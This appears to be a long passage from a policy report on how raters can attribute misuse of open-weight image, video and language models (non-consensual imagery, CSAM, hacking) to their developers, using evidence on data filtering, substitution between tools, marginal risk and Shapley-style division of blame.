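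These figures are counts of models rather than crimes, and nobody has a full picture of how people use the models. One person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, but a security executive and a counterterrorism researcher told NPR that such models have legitimate uses in cybersecurity research and in simulating terrorist attacks. A rater should therefore not count the existence of the 6,000 models as misuse.

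When a model stripped of its safeguards is used in a documented crime, there is a good case for counting much of the harm against the original developer. Stripping the model removed its refusals but added no new abilities, so its harmful abilities came from the developer. Any company releasing weights today can also expect someone to strip them, since a public site already hosts thousands of stripped models.

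The developer chooses what its model learns as well as what it refuses. People may be able to remove the refusals from any open-weight model, and the developer could argue that no better safeguard was available. But an image model that has learned little about sexual content is less able to produce it, even after its refusals are removed.

### A graded rule for attribution

Alteration by an outsider matters in both legal systems, but a court must convict or acquit, while a rater can give a case partial weight. The rule below weights each documented case by how much the offender's model differed from the one the developer released.

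| Model the offender used | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The released model, including compressed copies and copies with an optional filter switched off | 1 | The developer supplied the whole model |
| A slightly altered model, with its safeguards removed or a small add-on for a likeness or style | 0.5 | Most of the harmful ability was already there, but someone else chose to expose or direct it |
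| A heavily retrained model | 0.1 | Someone else added the harmful ability, though the developer supplied the general skill at making pictures |

The weights are a matter of judgement, so a rater should check whether other values would change the ranking of developers. For example, someone who only wants to assign blame might set the last weight to zero.

Whether an alteration counts as slight or heavy should depend on whether the released model could already make that kind of material, not on how long the retraining took. For CSAM, only a body with legal permission could test this. When several people have altered a model in turn, the rater should compare the final version with the original release, because many small changes can add up to a large one. If a merged model has parents from several developers, the case belongs to whichever one supplied the harmful ability. The rater cannot determine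 this from the shares in the merging formula, since a parent with a tenth of the weight could have supplied all the sexual content.

This rule rewards a developer for filtering its training data well, because abusers then have to retrain the model heavily, which makes each case count less against the developer. It gives no credit for a licence that forbids abuse. How much a case counts against the developer does not change the responsibility of users and platforms, so a rater can separately judge a platform for hosting the retrained model.

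The rule can be applied to the Anderegg prosecution even though the evidence is incomplete. Press reports say he used add-ons with Stable Diffusion. If that is right and the add-ons were small, the case has a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 1 if he used the model as released, and 0.1 if he used a heavily retrained derivative. The case is attributed to Stability AI if the base model was version 1.4, and to Runway if it was version 1.5, with a note that Stability AI supplied the computing power.

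The case therefore counts between 0.1 and 1 against the Stable Diffusion family, but it may not count against either company. Until a court convicts him and the court record names the model version, the rater should list the case under the family and leave both companies' scores unchanged. The name of the model file on his computer might be enough to show which company released the model.

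## Testing whether a careful release means less misuse

Raters give credit for process because they assume that careful releases lead to less harm. If that is wrong, a high process score shows only that a developer followed the checklist. The most direct test of this assumption for open-weight models is the video study by Kamachee and colleagues. In the January 2026 version, they compare ten video models from different developers, and then two generations of Stable Diffusion that Stability AI and its partners trained on differently filtered data.

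### Explicit use of ten video models

Kamachee and colleagues searched Hugging Face for general-purpose video generators from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the month before 8 October 2025. They found ten families, each covering every version of a named model and its derivatives. They then searched more than 50 websites, apps and chat servers for places where they could count explicit and ordinary material separately, and found three: Reddit, CivitAI and a site that archives CivitAI's models.

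On Reddit, they searched for each model's name in three large communities devoted to explicit AI imagery and three devoted to ordinary AI imagery. For models on CivitAI and the archive, they ran each search with the explicit-content filter off, then on, and took the difference as the explicit count. They counted CivitAI's videos separately, using a few explicit search words to find the explicit ones.

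A popular model will turn up often in any search, so they compared shares instead of raw counts:

ratio = share of explicit results ÷ share of ordinary results

Wan, for example, accounted for 40.08% of the explicit results on Reddit and 15.79% of the ordinary ones, a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means a model appears in explicit material more than its ordinary popularity would predict. The table lists the ratios beside what each developer reported about its safeguards.

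| Model family | Reddit | CivitAI and archive, models | CivitAI, videos | Safeguards reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 | Data filtering, briefly |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no figure | Licence terms on NCII, at length |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 | Licence terms on NCII, briefly |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 | None |
| SeedVR2 | 0.00 | 0.82 | no figure | None |
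| CogVideoX | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.61 | Data filtering and testing, briefly |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 0.30 | 0.71 | no figure | Licence terms on NCII, at length |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 0.46 | no figure | no figure | Licence terms on NCII, at length |
| Cosmos | 0.01 | 0.83 | no figure | Safeguards added after training, at length; data filtering and licence terms, briefly |
| Mochi 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | no figure | Data filtering, briefly |

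The three counts often conflict. Kamachee and colleagues name LTX-Video as one of four families that people use disproportionately for explicit content, but only the count of models supports this. Stable Video Diffusion, another of the four, is well above 1 on Reddit and below 1 on CivitAI. Wan is the only family above 1 in all three columns.

Wan's ratio of 1.04 for CivitAI videos understates how disproportionately it is used for explicit content, because the ratio can't go much higher for a model that dominates a site. Wan had 90.62% of the ordinary videos, so its ratio would have been only 1.10 even if it had made every explicit video. Comparing Wan with all the other families combined avoids this ceiling. Wan had 15.9 times as many explicit videos as the rest together and 9.7 times as many ordinary ones, which gives a ratio of about 1.6. The same calculation for Reddit gives about 3.6.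 Wan is therefore used disproportionately for explicit content on both sites, though much more so on Reddit.

### What the reported safeguards predict

The reported safeguards predict these ratios poorly. Stable Video Diffusion's licence deals with NCII at length, yet its Reddit ratio is the second highest of the ten. SeedVR2, the video-restoration model with no reported safeguards, had a ratio of 0.00.

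The five families whose licences mention NCII did worse on Reddit, with a median ratio of 0.46 against 0.05 for the other five. This doesn't show that licences encourage abuse, because developers may be more likely to write such terms when their models are good at depicting people, and two of the five families come from Stability AI, which had already seen people abuse Stable Diffusion. But the figures provide no evidence that the terms help. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* covers people who run the weights on their own machines, but its stated penalty is loss of access, which has little effect on someone who already has a copy.

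The evidence for data filtering looks stronger, but only on Reddit. Of the four developers that reported filtering, three have Reddit ratios below 0.1, and only Wan's is high. However, NVIDIA designed one of the three, Cosmos, for robots and other physical machines, so it may never have attracted people who make explicit videos. In the count of models on CivitAI and the archive, the median is 0.84 for the four families with reported filtering and 0.82 for the five others that have a figure.

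A rater may have little evidence of how well a developer filtered its training data. Alibaba's technical report for the model, *Wan* (2025), states in one sentence that an internal safety model scored all the training data and that the company used the scores to remove inappropriate content. The same passage gives a minimum length of four seconds for training videos, but no cut-off for the safety score and no estimate of how much explicit material got through. A checklist that awards one point for filtering would give Alibaba the same point as a developer that removed nearly all explicit material.

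A developer may also have filtered its data carefully without saying so. Kamachee and colleagues read only reports available in English, and they recorded how much each developer wrote about a safeguard, not how well it worked. They acknowledge that they could not directly analyse how safeguards affect harm because of the lack of reporting. Their comparison is a fair test of the information raters usually have, but a much weaker test of the safeguards themselves.

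### Explicit content as a stand-in for abuse

Kamachee and colleagues counted explicit content instead of NCII because looking for NCII raises legal and ethical problems. They note that some explicit material is cartoon-style and depicts no real person, though none of the ten families seemed to specialise in it.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* examined sexual imagery of real people, so it provides a check on the Reddit results. Its researchers collected 8,203 videos that users of one forum had posted between late January and early March 2026, and used commercial detection software to identify the likely source of each. Wan's 66.5% share supports the concern about it. HunyuanVideo came second with only 7.3%, so Stable Video Diffusion's share must have been smaller. On Reddit, however, Stable Video Diffusion had 45.51% of the explicit results, more than Wan. The software may have missed some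 Stable Video Diffusion videos, and tastes may have changed in the months between the two studies. But a rater relying on Reddit would have marked down Stable Video Diffusion almost as heavily as Wan, which the forum data do little to support.

The forum count doesn't show whether abusers favor Wan more than other people do. Wan's 66.5% share of that count is over four times its share of ordinary results on Reddit, but well below its share of ordinary videos on CivitAI. The answer depends on which site better reflects ordinary use, and neither site was meant to measure that.

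The problem is clearer with image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* found that Flux derivatives were four times as likely as Stable Diffusion derivatives to imitate a real person, although similar shares had names that advertised sexual content (4.8% for Flux and 3.7% for Stable Diffusion). The rate of imitation is closer to what a rater of NCII needs to know. A rater who counted only explicit derivatives would conclude that the two families were about equally prone to misuse.

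A comparison with xAI's hosted video generator, Grok Imagine, is also hard to interpret. In a footnote, Kamachee and colleagues give it a Reddit ratio of 0.58, against 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. Their main results for Wan and Stable Video Diffusion are 2.54 and 1.90, both about 1.83 times the footnote's figures, as they would be if the footnote used raw counts instead of shares. If the Grok figure is also a raw ratio, its equivalent in shares is about 1.06, which would mean Grok was not under-represented in explicit material. Either way, the November 2025 figure did not predict the mass abuse of Grok's image editor a month later.

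Search counts are also imprecise. One Reddit post can mention several models, and the number of search results is not the number of videos. Cosmos and mochi are everyday words, which may be why Mochi 1 has 13.6% of the ordinary model results on CivitAI and its archive but only 4.37% of the ordinary results on Reddit. A difference between two models with ratios of, say, 0.7 and 0.9 is probably not meaningful.

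### Stable Diffusion before and after filtering

Comparing two generations of the same model avoids some of these difficulties. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022, three months after the first version, and this time used a classifier from LAION to remove adult images from the training data. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, told users the reason was that the company could not let the model make both pictures of children and pornography, which would be a recipe for disaster (Meyer, 2022, *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint*).

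Kamachee and colleagues searched CivitAI for explicit images and got at least 179,345 results for versions 1.x and 128 for versions 2.x. The real gap is probably larger, because one search reached the site's display limit of 100,000. They also found 37,075 explicit derivatives of 1.x and 186 of 2.x, a 199-fold difference.

Much of that difference has nothing to do with sex, because people made far more derivatives of every kind from 1.x. For each ordinary derivative there were 0.49 explicit ones in the 1.x generation and 0.20 in the 2.x generation. Dividing the explicit counts by these ratios gives about 75,700 ordinary derivatives of 1.x and 930 of 2.x. The gap then splits into two factors:

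37,075 ÷ 186 ≈ (75,700 ÷ 930) × (0.49 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 81 × 2.45 ≈ 199

Version 1.x was about 81 times as popular as 2.x for ordinary purposes, and its derivatives leaned 2.45 times as strongly towards explicit use. If 2.x had leaned as strongly as 1.x, it would have had about 456 explicit derivatives instead of 186. This reduction of nearly 60% is substantial but much smaller than the raw counts suggest.

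The filter was one reason for the lower popularity of 2.x, so a rater who discards the factor of 81 as popularity and credits the filter with only the remaining 2.45 misses part of its effect. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the filter "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Some users also wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make explicit content. If a modifier who would have uploaded three ordinary derivatives and one explicit one stays with 1.x for this reason, both of the counts for 2.x fall because of the filter, and adjusting for popularity hides part of that effect.

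Other changes also drove users away. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the component that turns a written request into numbers the model can use. According to The Decoder, Mostaque said that the data used to train the old encoder, from OpenAI, included many celebrities and artists, while LAION's data did not. Users also had to learn new ways of writing requests. The filter caused none of these changes, so it can't account for the whole factor of 81. Even the 2.45 may be partly due to the encoder, because a model that can't produce celebrities' likenesses is less useful for making sexual images of them.

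The filter probably reduced explicit derivatives by a factor of between about 2 and 199. This is good evidence that filtering can matter, but the range is too wide for a rater to set a weight based on it. People could also keep using 1.x, so the small number of explicit derivatives of 2.x does not show that total abuse fell.

Data for a better test may already exist. In December 2022, after complaints, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. The filter's classifier scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe, and the cut-off for removing images rose from 0.1 to 0.98, according to Stability AI's model card. Kamachee and colleagues combined 2.0 and 2.1 into one 2.x total. Counting their derivatives separately would show the filter's effect more clearly than comparing either with 1.x, because 2.0 and 2.1 came from the same developer within weeks of each other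 and used the same new text encoder. The comparison would still be imperfect, since 2.1 also had more training and soon replaced 2.0.

### What a determined user can restore

Filtering is much less effective against someone determined to get round it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) points out that other researchers got explicit images out of Stable Diffusion 2.x. Its own experiments concern the alternative that Mostaque had turned down, which is to remove pictures of children and leave the adult material in. Child-safety organisations recommend separating the two kinds of image this way, and several large AI companies have promised to follow their recommendations.

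Creţu and colleagues trained image generators with and without pictures of children and tested them with a lawful stand-in for abuse imagery. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the children in the data, which would leave millions of pictures of children in a dataset of billions. They conclude that this kind of filtering gives limited protection to hosted models and none to open-weight ones, because further training can restore what the filter removed. In a separate test, further training taught the model the missing subject even when the original data contained no trace of it. Filtering also had side effects, such as making the model worse at drawing playgrounds in one of the two datasets.

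These findings are consistent with the counts from CivitAI, because Creţu and colleagues measured what a capable person could do with a model, while the counts reflect what people chose to do. Most users will not retrain a model if another one already does what they want. A filter can therefore discourage casual misuse without stopping the most committed offenders. A rater concerned with CSAM should give a filter less credit than one concerned with teenagers making sexual images of their classmates, since offenders who make CSAM are already willing to break serious laws and do technical work.

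### How well process predicts deaths in hospitals

Hospitals provide a much larger test of whether process measures predict outcomes. In the early 2000s Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began publishing how often hospitals gave recommended care. *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates* (Werner and Bradlow, 2006) compared ten of these measures with death rates at 3,657 hospitals, adjusting for differences between patients. Five measures covered heart attack care, such as giving aspirin on arrival, and the other five covered care for heart failure and pneumonia.

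Hospitals with better scores had slightly lower death rates. For heart attacks, hospitals at the 75th percentile of scores had 30-day death rates 0.6 percentage points lower than those at the 25th, and one-year death rates 1.2 points lower. For heart failure the difference was at most 0.2 points, and for pneumonia at most 0.5. Bradley, Herrin and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, found that, across 962 hospitals, the heart-attack measures together explained only 6.0% of the variation in 30-day death rates.

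Another study may have found much the same effect, though its result seems more encouraging because it is reported in different units. The Commonwealth Fund (2007) quotes the study's lead author, Ashish Jha, as saying that high performance went with 7% to 15% lower odds of death for each condition. If 10% of patients die at a low-scoring hospital, that reduction means 8.6% to 9.4% die at a high-scoring one, a difference of 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

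Medicare official Michael Rapp responded to Werner and Bradlow's study by saying that all 22 of the agency's measures would probably have shown larger differences, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Mortality Rates Differ Little Despite Rankings*. He may have been right, but a longer checklist helps only if the new items predict outcomes. The Hospitalist describes research by Fonarow and colleagues in which only one of the heart-failure measures, prescribing certain drugs at discharge, had much relation to deaths. Averaging that measure with the others would have weakened the one useful signal, so AI raters have good reason to weight each item separately.

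Clinical studies had already shown that the treatments behind these hospital measures work, yet the measures predict deaths only weakly. Almost nobody has tested the items that AI raters use, so raters should not expect a strong link between those items and misuse.

*Hospital Performance Measures and Quality of Care* (Werner, Bradlow and Asch, 2008) found in the same data that, for most of the heart-attack measures, the differences in deaths were three times as large as the treatments themselves could explain. Hospitals that reliably gave aspirin were probably doing other things well that nobody recorded. Similarly, a developer that documents its filtering in detail may be careful in ways that no checklist covers. That makes the documentation useful for forecasting even if the filter itself does little, but less useful as an incentive, because careless developers can copy the paperwork.

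The comparison of video models covered only ten models, so it could have missed a real effect of about the size found in hospitals. The hospital measures explained 6% of the variation, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. A researcher would need roughly 130 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a link that weak. The comparison can rule out only a very close link between reported process and explicit use.

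### Which process items have earned weight

Removing sexual material from the training data has the strongest case for substantial weight. The evidence comes from a single, messy case, Stable Diffusion 2.x, but no other item has comparable evidence from actual use. The credit should depend on what the developer can show about the cut-off it used, how much it removed, and how much an outside check found afterwards. A one-sentence statement like Alibaba's should earn very little credit.

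On present evidence, a rater should give an open-weight release little credit for removing pictures of children from the training data. The rater should still require every developer to remove actual abuse images, whether or not doing so changes what the model can do.

Raters so far have no grounds to count licence terms against non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as a precaution. They could, however, cite those terms as evidence that the developer foresaw the misuse, as a German prosecutor could.

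The evidence for safeguards added after training comes from laboratory tests. Kamachee and colleagues cite a method for suppressing explicit output that withstood up to 2,500 steps of further training, but they say that people can partly undo most existing methods. Among the ten video models, only Cosmos came with a detailed account of such safeguards, and its intended use could explain its low ratios. For now, raters should credit developers that publish the results of trying to defeat their own safeguards.

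Such tests need a common measure, and Creţu and colleagues suggest one. They call a model secure against a particular attacker if

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and check one image, Q is the number of attempts before the attacker is likely to succeed, and t_max is a period long enough to make the attempt pointless, such as 20 years. With open weights the attacker can make as many attempts as he likes, so they argue that t₁ should be close to the effort of training a new model from scratch. No current developer is likely to meet that standard. But a rater could still compare developers by their values of t₁, and give more credit to one whose safeguards take weeks to undo than to one whose safeguards take an afternoon.

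None of the ten developers reported using staged release, in which a developer first offers a model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later, so there is no record by which to judge it. The idea is sensible because the developer can see how people misuse the model while there is still time to change it. A rater could give small provisional credit to a developer that reports what it learned during the hosted stage and what it changed before publishing the weights.

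## Estimating what the release added

Without Stable Diffusion, some of the people who made abusive images with it would have used Photoshop, a face-swapping program or another company's model. To estimate how much misuse the release added, a rater has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private, which nobody can observe.

### Marginal risk

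Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call this difference marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They define it as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what hosted models or older technology already allow.

One framework for estimating the risk added by releasing a model openly has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The second and third steps are to describe how much of that harm already occurs without open models and how well existing defences work against it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models increase the harm. The last two steps are to consider how easily people could build new defences, and to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

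For non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk. People had long faked such pictures with Photoshop, and users of one bot on Telegram, a messaging service, had already made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with cruder AI. But open models let someone make a derivative model that imitated a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use it. Developers of hosted models could at least enforce some limits.

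They judged the marginal risk low for a different threat, the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded at it with open models. That judgement is now out of date, which shows why an estimate of marginal risk should state when it was made. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2026, reports that leading open-weight models did about as well on hacking tests as the best hosted models of four to seven months earlier.

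Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of their framework and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. Those six had not shown that open models increased the harm, though they were not necessarily wrong. The framework does not weigh the benefits of a release against the risks, and it covers only known kinds of misuse.

### Forecasts and judgements

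Developers use marginal risk to forecast the effects of a release. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss language models in August 2025, its researchers compared them with open-weight models already available from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI emphasized this comparison more than in earlier releases because it could do little after releasing the weights.

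On a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that other open-weight models did about as well, so by this measure the release added little. The comparison would also tend to exaggerate the difference between gpt-oss and those models, because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to bring out its dangerous abilities but tested the others as their developers had released them.

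*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such comparisons to decide how much testing a model needs. A model more capable than the best hosted ones would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only a simplified evaluation. The paper acknowledges that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools. Some of its contributors work at Z.ai, which releases open-weight models and so has an interest in where these thresholds are set.

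Raters estimate marginal risk after a release, when they know how people used the model and which competitors appeared. This knowledge can change the estimate. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, when nothing comparable is available, and a competitor unexpectedly releases an equally capable one in February. In January the developer should have expected its release to add a lot of misuse, but in hindsight it added about a month's worth. A rating that assigns blame should use the January forecast, because the competitor's timing was luck, while one that informs the public about harm should use the later estimate.

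The rater also has to choose what to compare the release with. Kapoor and colleagues note that the comparison can be hypothetical, such as offering the same model only as a hosted service. For assigning blame, a good comparison is the same open-weight release with reasonable precautions. If filtering the training data would have prevented 30 of 100 incidents, the developer's carelessness added 30, even if keeping the weights private would have prevented 90.

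### A simple formula

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

added misuse = recorded misuse × (1 − s)

The substitution rate, s, is the share of the misuse that would have occurred anyway with another tool. If investigators trace 1,000 incidents to a model and 80% of them would have happened without it, the release added 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 incidents.

The result depends heavily on s. If s is actually 90%, the release added 100 incidents, and if s is 70%, the release added 300. An error of ten percentage points therefore changes the result by half, and a rater will seldom know s to within ten points.

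The formula also treats each incident as something that either would or would not have happened without the release, but a worse tool may only reduce the amount of abuse. Say ten offenders each make 100 images with a model. Without it, eight of them would have used slower software and made ten images each, and the other two would have made none. The release therefore added 920 images, but applying the 80% substitution rate among offenders gives only 200. A rater should estimate how much material people would have made with the next best tool, as well as how many of them would have used it.

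Switching tools can also change an offender's chance of being caught. *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites the child-safety expert Rebecca Portnoff, who told Bloomberg that the lack of oversight of downloaded models "gives offenders a perceived sense of safety". If offenders had to use a hosted service instead, the provider might block their requests or report them to the police, and some offenders would be too afraid to try.

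### When either of two models would have been enough

The formula can also give every developer a score of zero for abuse that their releases together made possible. Suppose two developers release equivalent image generators, and abusers make 100 images that they could have made with either one. If the first developer had kept its model private, the abusers would have used the second, so the first release added nothing, and the same reasoning applies to the second release. Both developers score zero, although there would have been no abuse if both had kept their models private.

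Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the gains from cooperation avoids this result. The rater considers every order in which the models could have been released, calculates how much misuse each model would have added in each order, and averages the results for each model. Whichever of the two equivalent models comes first adds 100 images and the other adds none, so each developer's share is (100 + 0) ÷ 2 = 50 images.

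The method also works when the models are unequal. In the table, model A could have produced all 100 images and model B only 60 of them.

| Order of release | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 100 | 0 |
| B, then A | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 30 |

If abusers could have made 20 of the 100 images with Photoshop, the rater subtracts those first. The rater then divides the remaining 80 equally between two equivalent models, assigning 40 to each.

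Under Shapley's method, the developers' shares add up to the misuse that their models added, and a developer can't reduce its score to zero by pointing to a competitor. The method also gives each developer a reason to take care. Under the simple formula, a developer with an equivalent competitor already scores zero, so filtering its training data can't improve its score. Under Shapley's method, effective filtering would cut its share from 50 to 0.

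But the competitor would then have a share of 100 instead of 50, although it had done nothing new. The reverse is worse, because a careless developer benefits when other developers are careless too. With ten equivalent models each developer's share falls to 10, and with 500 it falls to 0.2. The method also requires an estimate of how much misuse would have occurred with every possible combination of models. Ten models have 1,024 combinations, and nobody has data on any except the one that developers actually released.

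A rater could reasonably use Shapley's method to tell the public how much harm each of two or three similar models did. It is a poor measure of blame, because developers who skip the same precaution are equally careless however many competitors they have. It also doesn't determine how much of each model's share belongs to the people who altered it, which the weights for derivatives are meant to cover.

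### Rising baselines and first movers

Raters compare each new open-weight release with a world that already includes the earlier ones. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which a long series of small increases in risk ends with the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. If ten releases each raise misuse by 10%, each increase looks modest, but together they bring misuse to about 2.6 times its original level.

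*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparing new open-weight models only with earlier ones a "slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". An open-weight model permanently raises the baseline for later comparisons, whereas a company can lower it again by withdrawing a hosted model that turns out to be dangerous. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative effect of their releases.

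A moving baseline also puts nearly all the blame on the first developer. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the model was far easier to misuse than existing tools, so its marginal risk was high. Later developers can compare their image models with a world that already contains Stable Diffusion, even though they know much more about how people abuse such models than Stability AI did. A measure of blame should rise as the danger becomes better known, but marginal risk tends to fall.

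There is still some reason to hold the first developer responsible for more of the harm. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the first widely available models set users' expectations and the norms of the communities that form around them. If they are right, Stable Diffusion made later models easier to abuse, because people already had the software and the habits.

A rater could avoid the rising baseline by comparing every image model with the tools available at a fixed date, such as July 2022. Doing this separately for each developer would count the same harm more than once, since the rater would attribute all 100 images to each of two equivalent models. A better method is to estimate how much all the open-weight image models together added, then divide that total according to how often investigators find each model in use. This is cruder than Shapley's method, but it relies on data that a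 rater might have.

### Evidence that abusers switch tools

People who wanted sexual images kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 after Stability AI released the filtered version 2.0. An unfiltered version 2.0 would so probably have attracted many people who were already making explicit images with 1.5. This is good evidence of substitution, but it comes from a case where users already had a suitable tool and only had to keep using it.

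In May 2025, CivitAI banned models of real people after new regulations and pressure from payment processors, which forced users to move elsewhere. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to those making sexual images of people without their consent. According to Kamachee and colleagues, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

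The uploads do not clearly show that bans achieve nothing, though they are often taken as proof of it. *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted almost 35,000 derivatives of this kind, so the uploads replaced only about a seventh of the public supply. The true loss was probably less than the remaining six-sevenths, because users may have saved the most popular models first and kept others privately. Measuring how much abuse the ban prevented would require comparing the number of images people made before and after it, and no such comparison seems to exist.

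The number of alternatives has also grown. Tangermann reports that Portnoff told Bloomberg offenders use more than 500 open models to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM), compared with fewer than a dozen two years earlier. An offender who lost access to one model in 2026 could choose among hundreds of others, so a typical release today probably adds less than one in 2022 did.

However, Tangermann does not report how many of the 500 are derivatives of the same few releases. If most of them descend from Stable Diffusion, they are substitutes for one another but not for Stable Diffusion, because they would not exist without it. A rater estimating what that release added should count only alternatives with a different origin.

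The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. Tangermann puts the 2025 figure above 1.5 million. This increase does not by itself show that the models created new abuse, because the reports cover only cases involving AI and would also rise if offenders had merely switched from older methods. The totals also combine cases involving open-weight and hosted models.

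### Why switching is rarely complete

Kamachee and colleagues call the belief in full substitution the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. On this view, safeguards on the next video generator are pointless because people can already use Wan. They reply that inconvenience deters many people, even if a determined person can overcome it.

Their main evidence comes from online piracy. They cite research by Smith which found that legal sales rose by 11–14% when search engines removed links to pirated material, even though anyone willing to look harder could still find it. They also cite a study by Danaher and colleagues, in which people moved towards legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

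These studies give good reason to doubt that s is 100%, but a rater cannot determine s from them. A 14% rise in legal sales does not imply a 14% fall in piracy, because some of the new buyers may previously have neither bought nor pirated. Also, people who give up on pirating a film can buy it, whereas someone who wants a fake sexual image of a classmate has no legal version and might either give up or try harder.

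Kamachee and colleagues add that many of the people who make NCII are minors, though they give no percentage. This matters because a teenager acting on impulse, with little technical skill, should be easier to deter than an adult who has collected abuse imagery for years.

However, many of these teenagers probably use websites and apps rather than running a model themselves. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted over 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023, according to Kamachee and colleagues. A safeguard in the original model will stop these visitors only if the people who run the services can't get around it, and those people have skills and paying customers. A rater should therefore estimate substitution separately for people who run models at home, app operators and committed CSAM offenders.

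### How soon substitutes arrive for language models

Some commentators think substitution is already complete for language models. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that nobody can now restrict AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users, because "the genie is out of the bottle". That may be true of the abilities open-weight models have today, but hosted models usually gain new abilities first. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to catch up.

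*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the best hosted models on a general index of ability as of 3 December 2026. It puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

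The lag seems to be longer for hacking. AISI estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months passed between Anthropic announcing a restricted model that could build sophisticated attacks on its own and the release of GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities.

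These lags suggest a rough limit on how long a single release can add to misuse. If a developer published the weights of a model as capable as the best hosted one, other open-weight developers would probably match it in about three to seven months. After that, abusers would have had an equivalent tool anyway. If people misused the model 50 times a month for 20 months, the release would have added between 150 and 350 of the 1,000 incidents.

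Most open-weight models are less capable than the best hosted ones when they are released, so they can add to misuse for a shorter time, or not at all. Ergo scored 323 on Raschka's index when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. People had been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, since 4 November. By this measure Ergo gave abusers nothing new, though it could be better at a harmful task that a general index doesn't measure.

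A short period can still matter a great deal. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best hosted models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. An early release shortens that time, so the misuse it adds may do more damage than the same number of incidents a year later.

The calculation also assumes that competitors would have caught up just as quickly without the release. Developers often build on one another's open models, so withholding one might have delayed the others. A competing model with the same abilities also may not be an equal substitute if it costs more to use. In AISI's comparison of hacking tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost an average of $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A budget that covers thousands of attempts with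 V4-Pro might cover only a few dozen with Opus 4.5.

AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, and raters of image models should be especially careful. According to Thorn, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders two years after its release, even though more capable models had appeared. The release date of a better image model is therefore a poor guide to when people stop relying on the old one.

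### Giving a range

Nobody appears to have measured the substitution rate for any open-weight model, so a rater who reports that a release added exactly 200 incidents is guessing. But a rater can at least estimate a range from the details of the recorded cases. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 incidents took place before any comparable tool was available, and that in another 250 the offender already had a different program that could have produced the same material.

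The rater's low estimate counts only the first 150 incidents, assuming that everyone else would have switched. The high estimate counts all but the 250, assuming that nobody else would have. The release therefore added between 150 and 750 of the recorded incidents. The rater should state alongside this range which alternative to the release it assumes, which other tools it treats as comparable, and when each became available.

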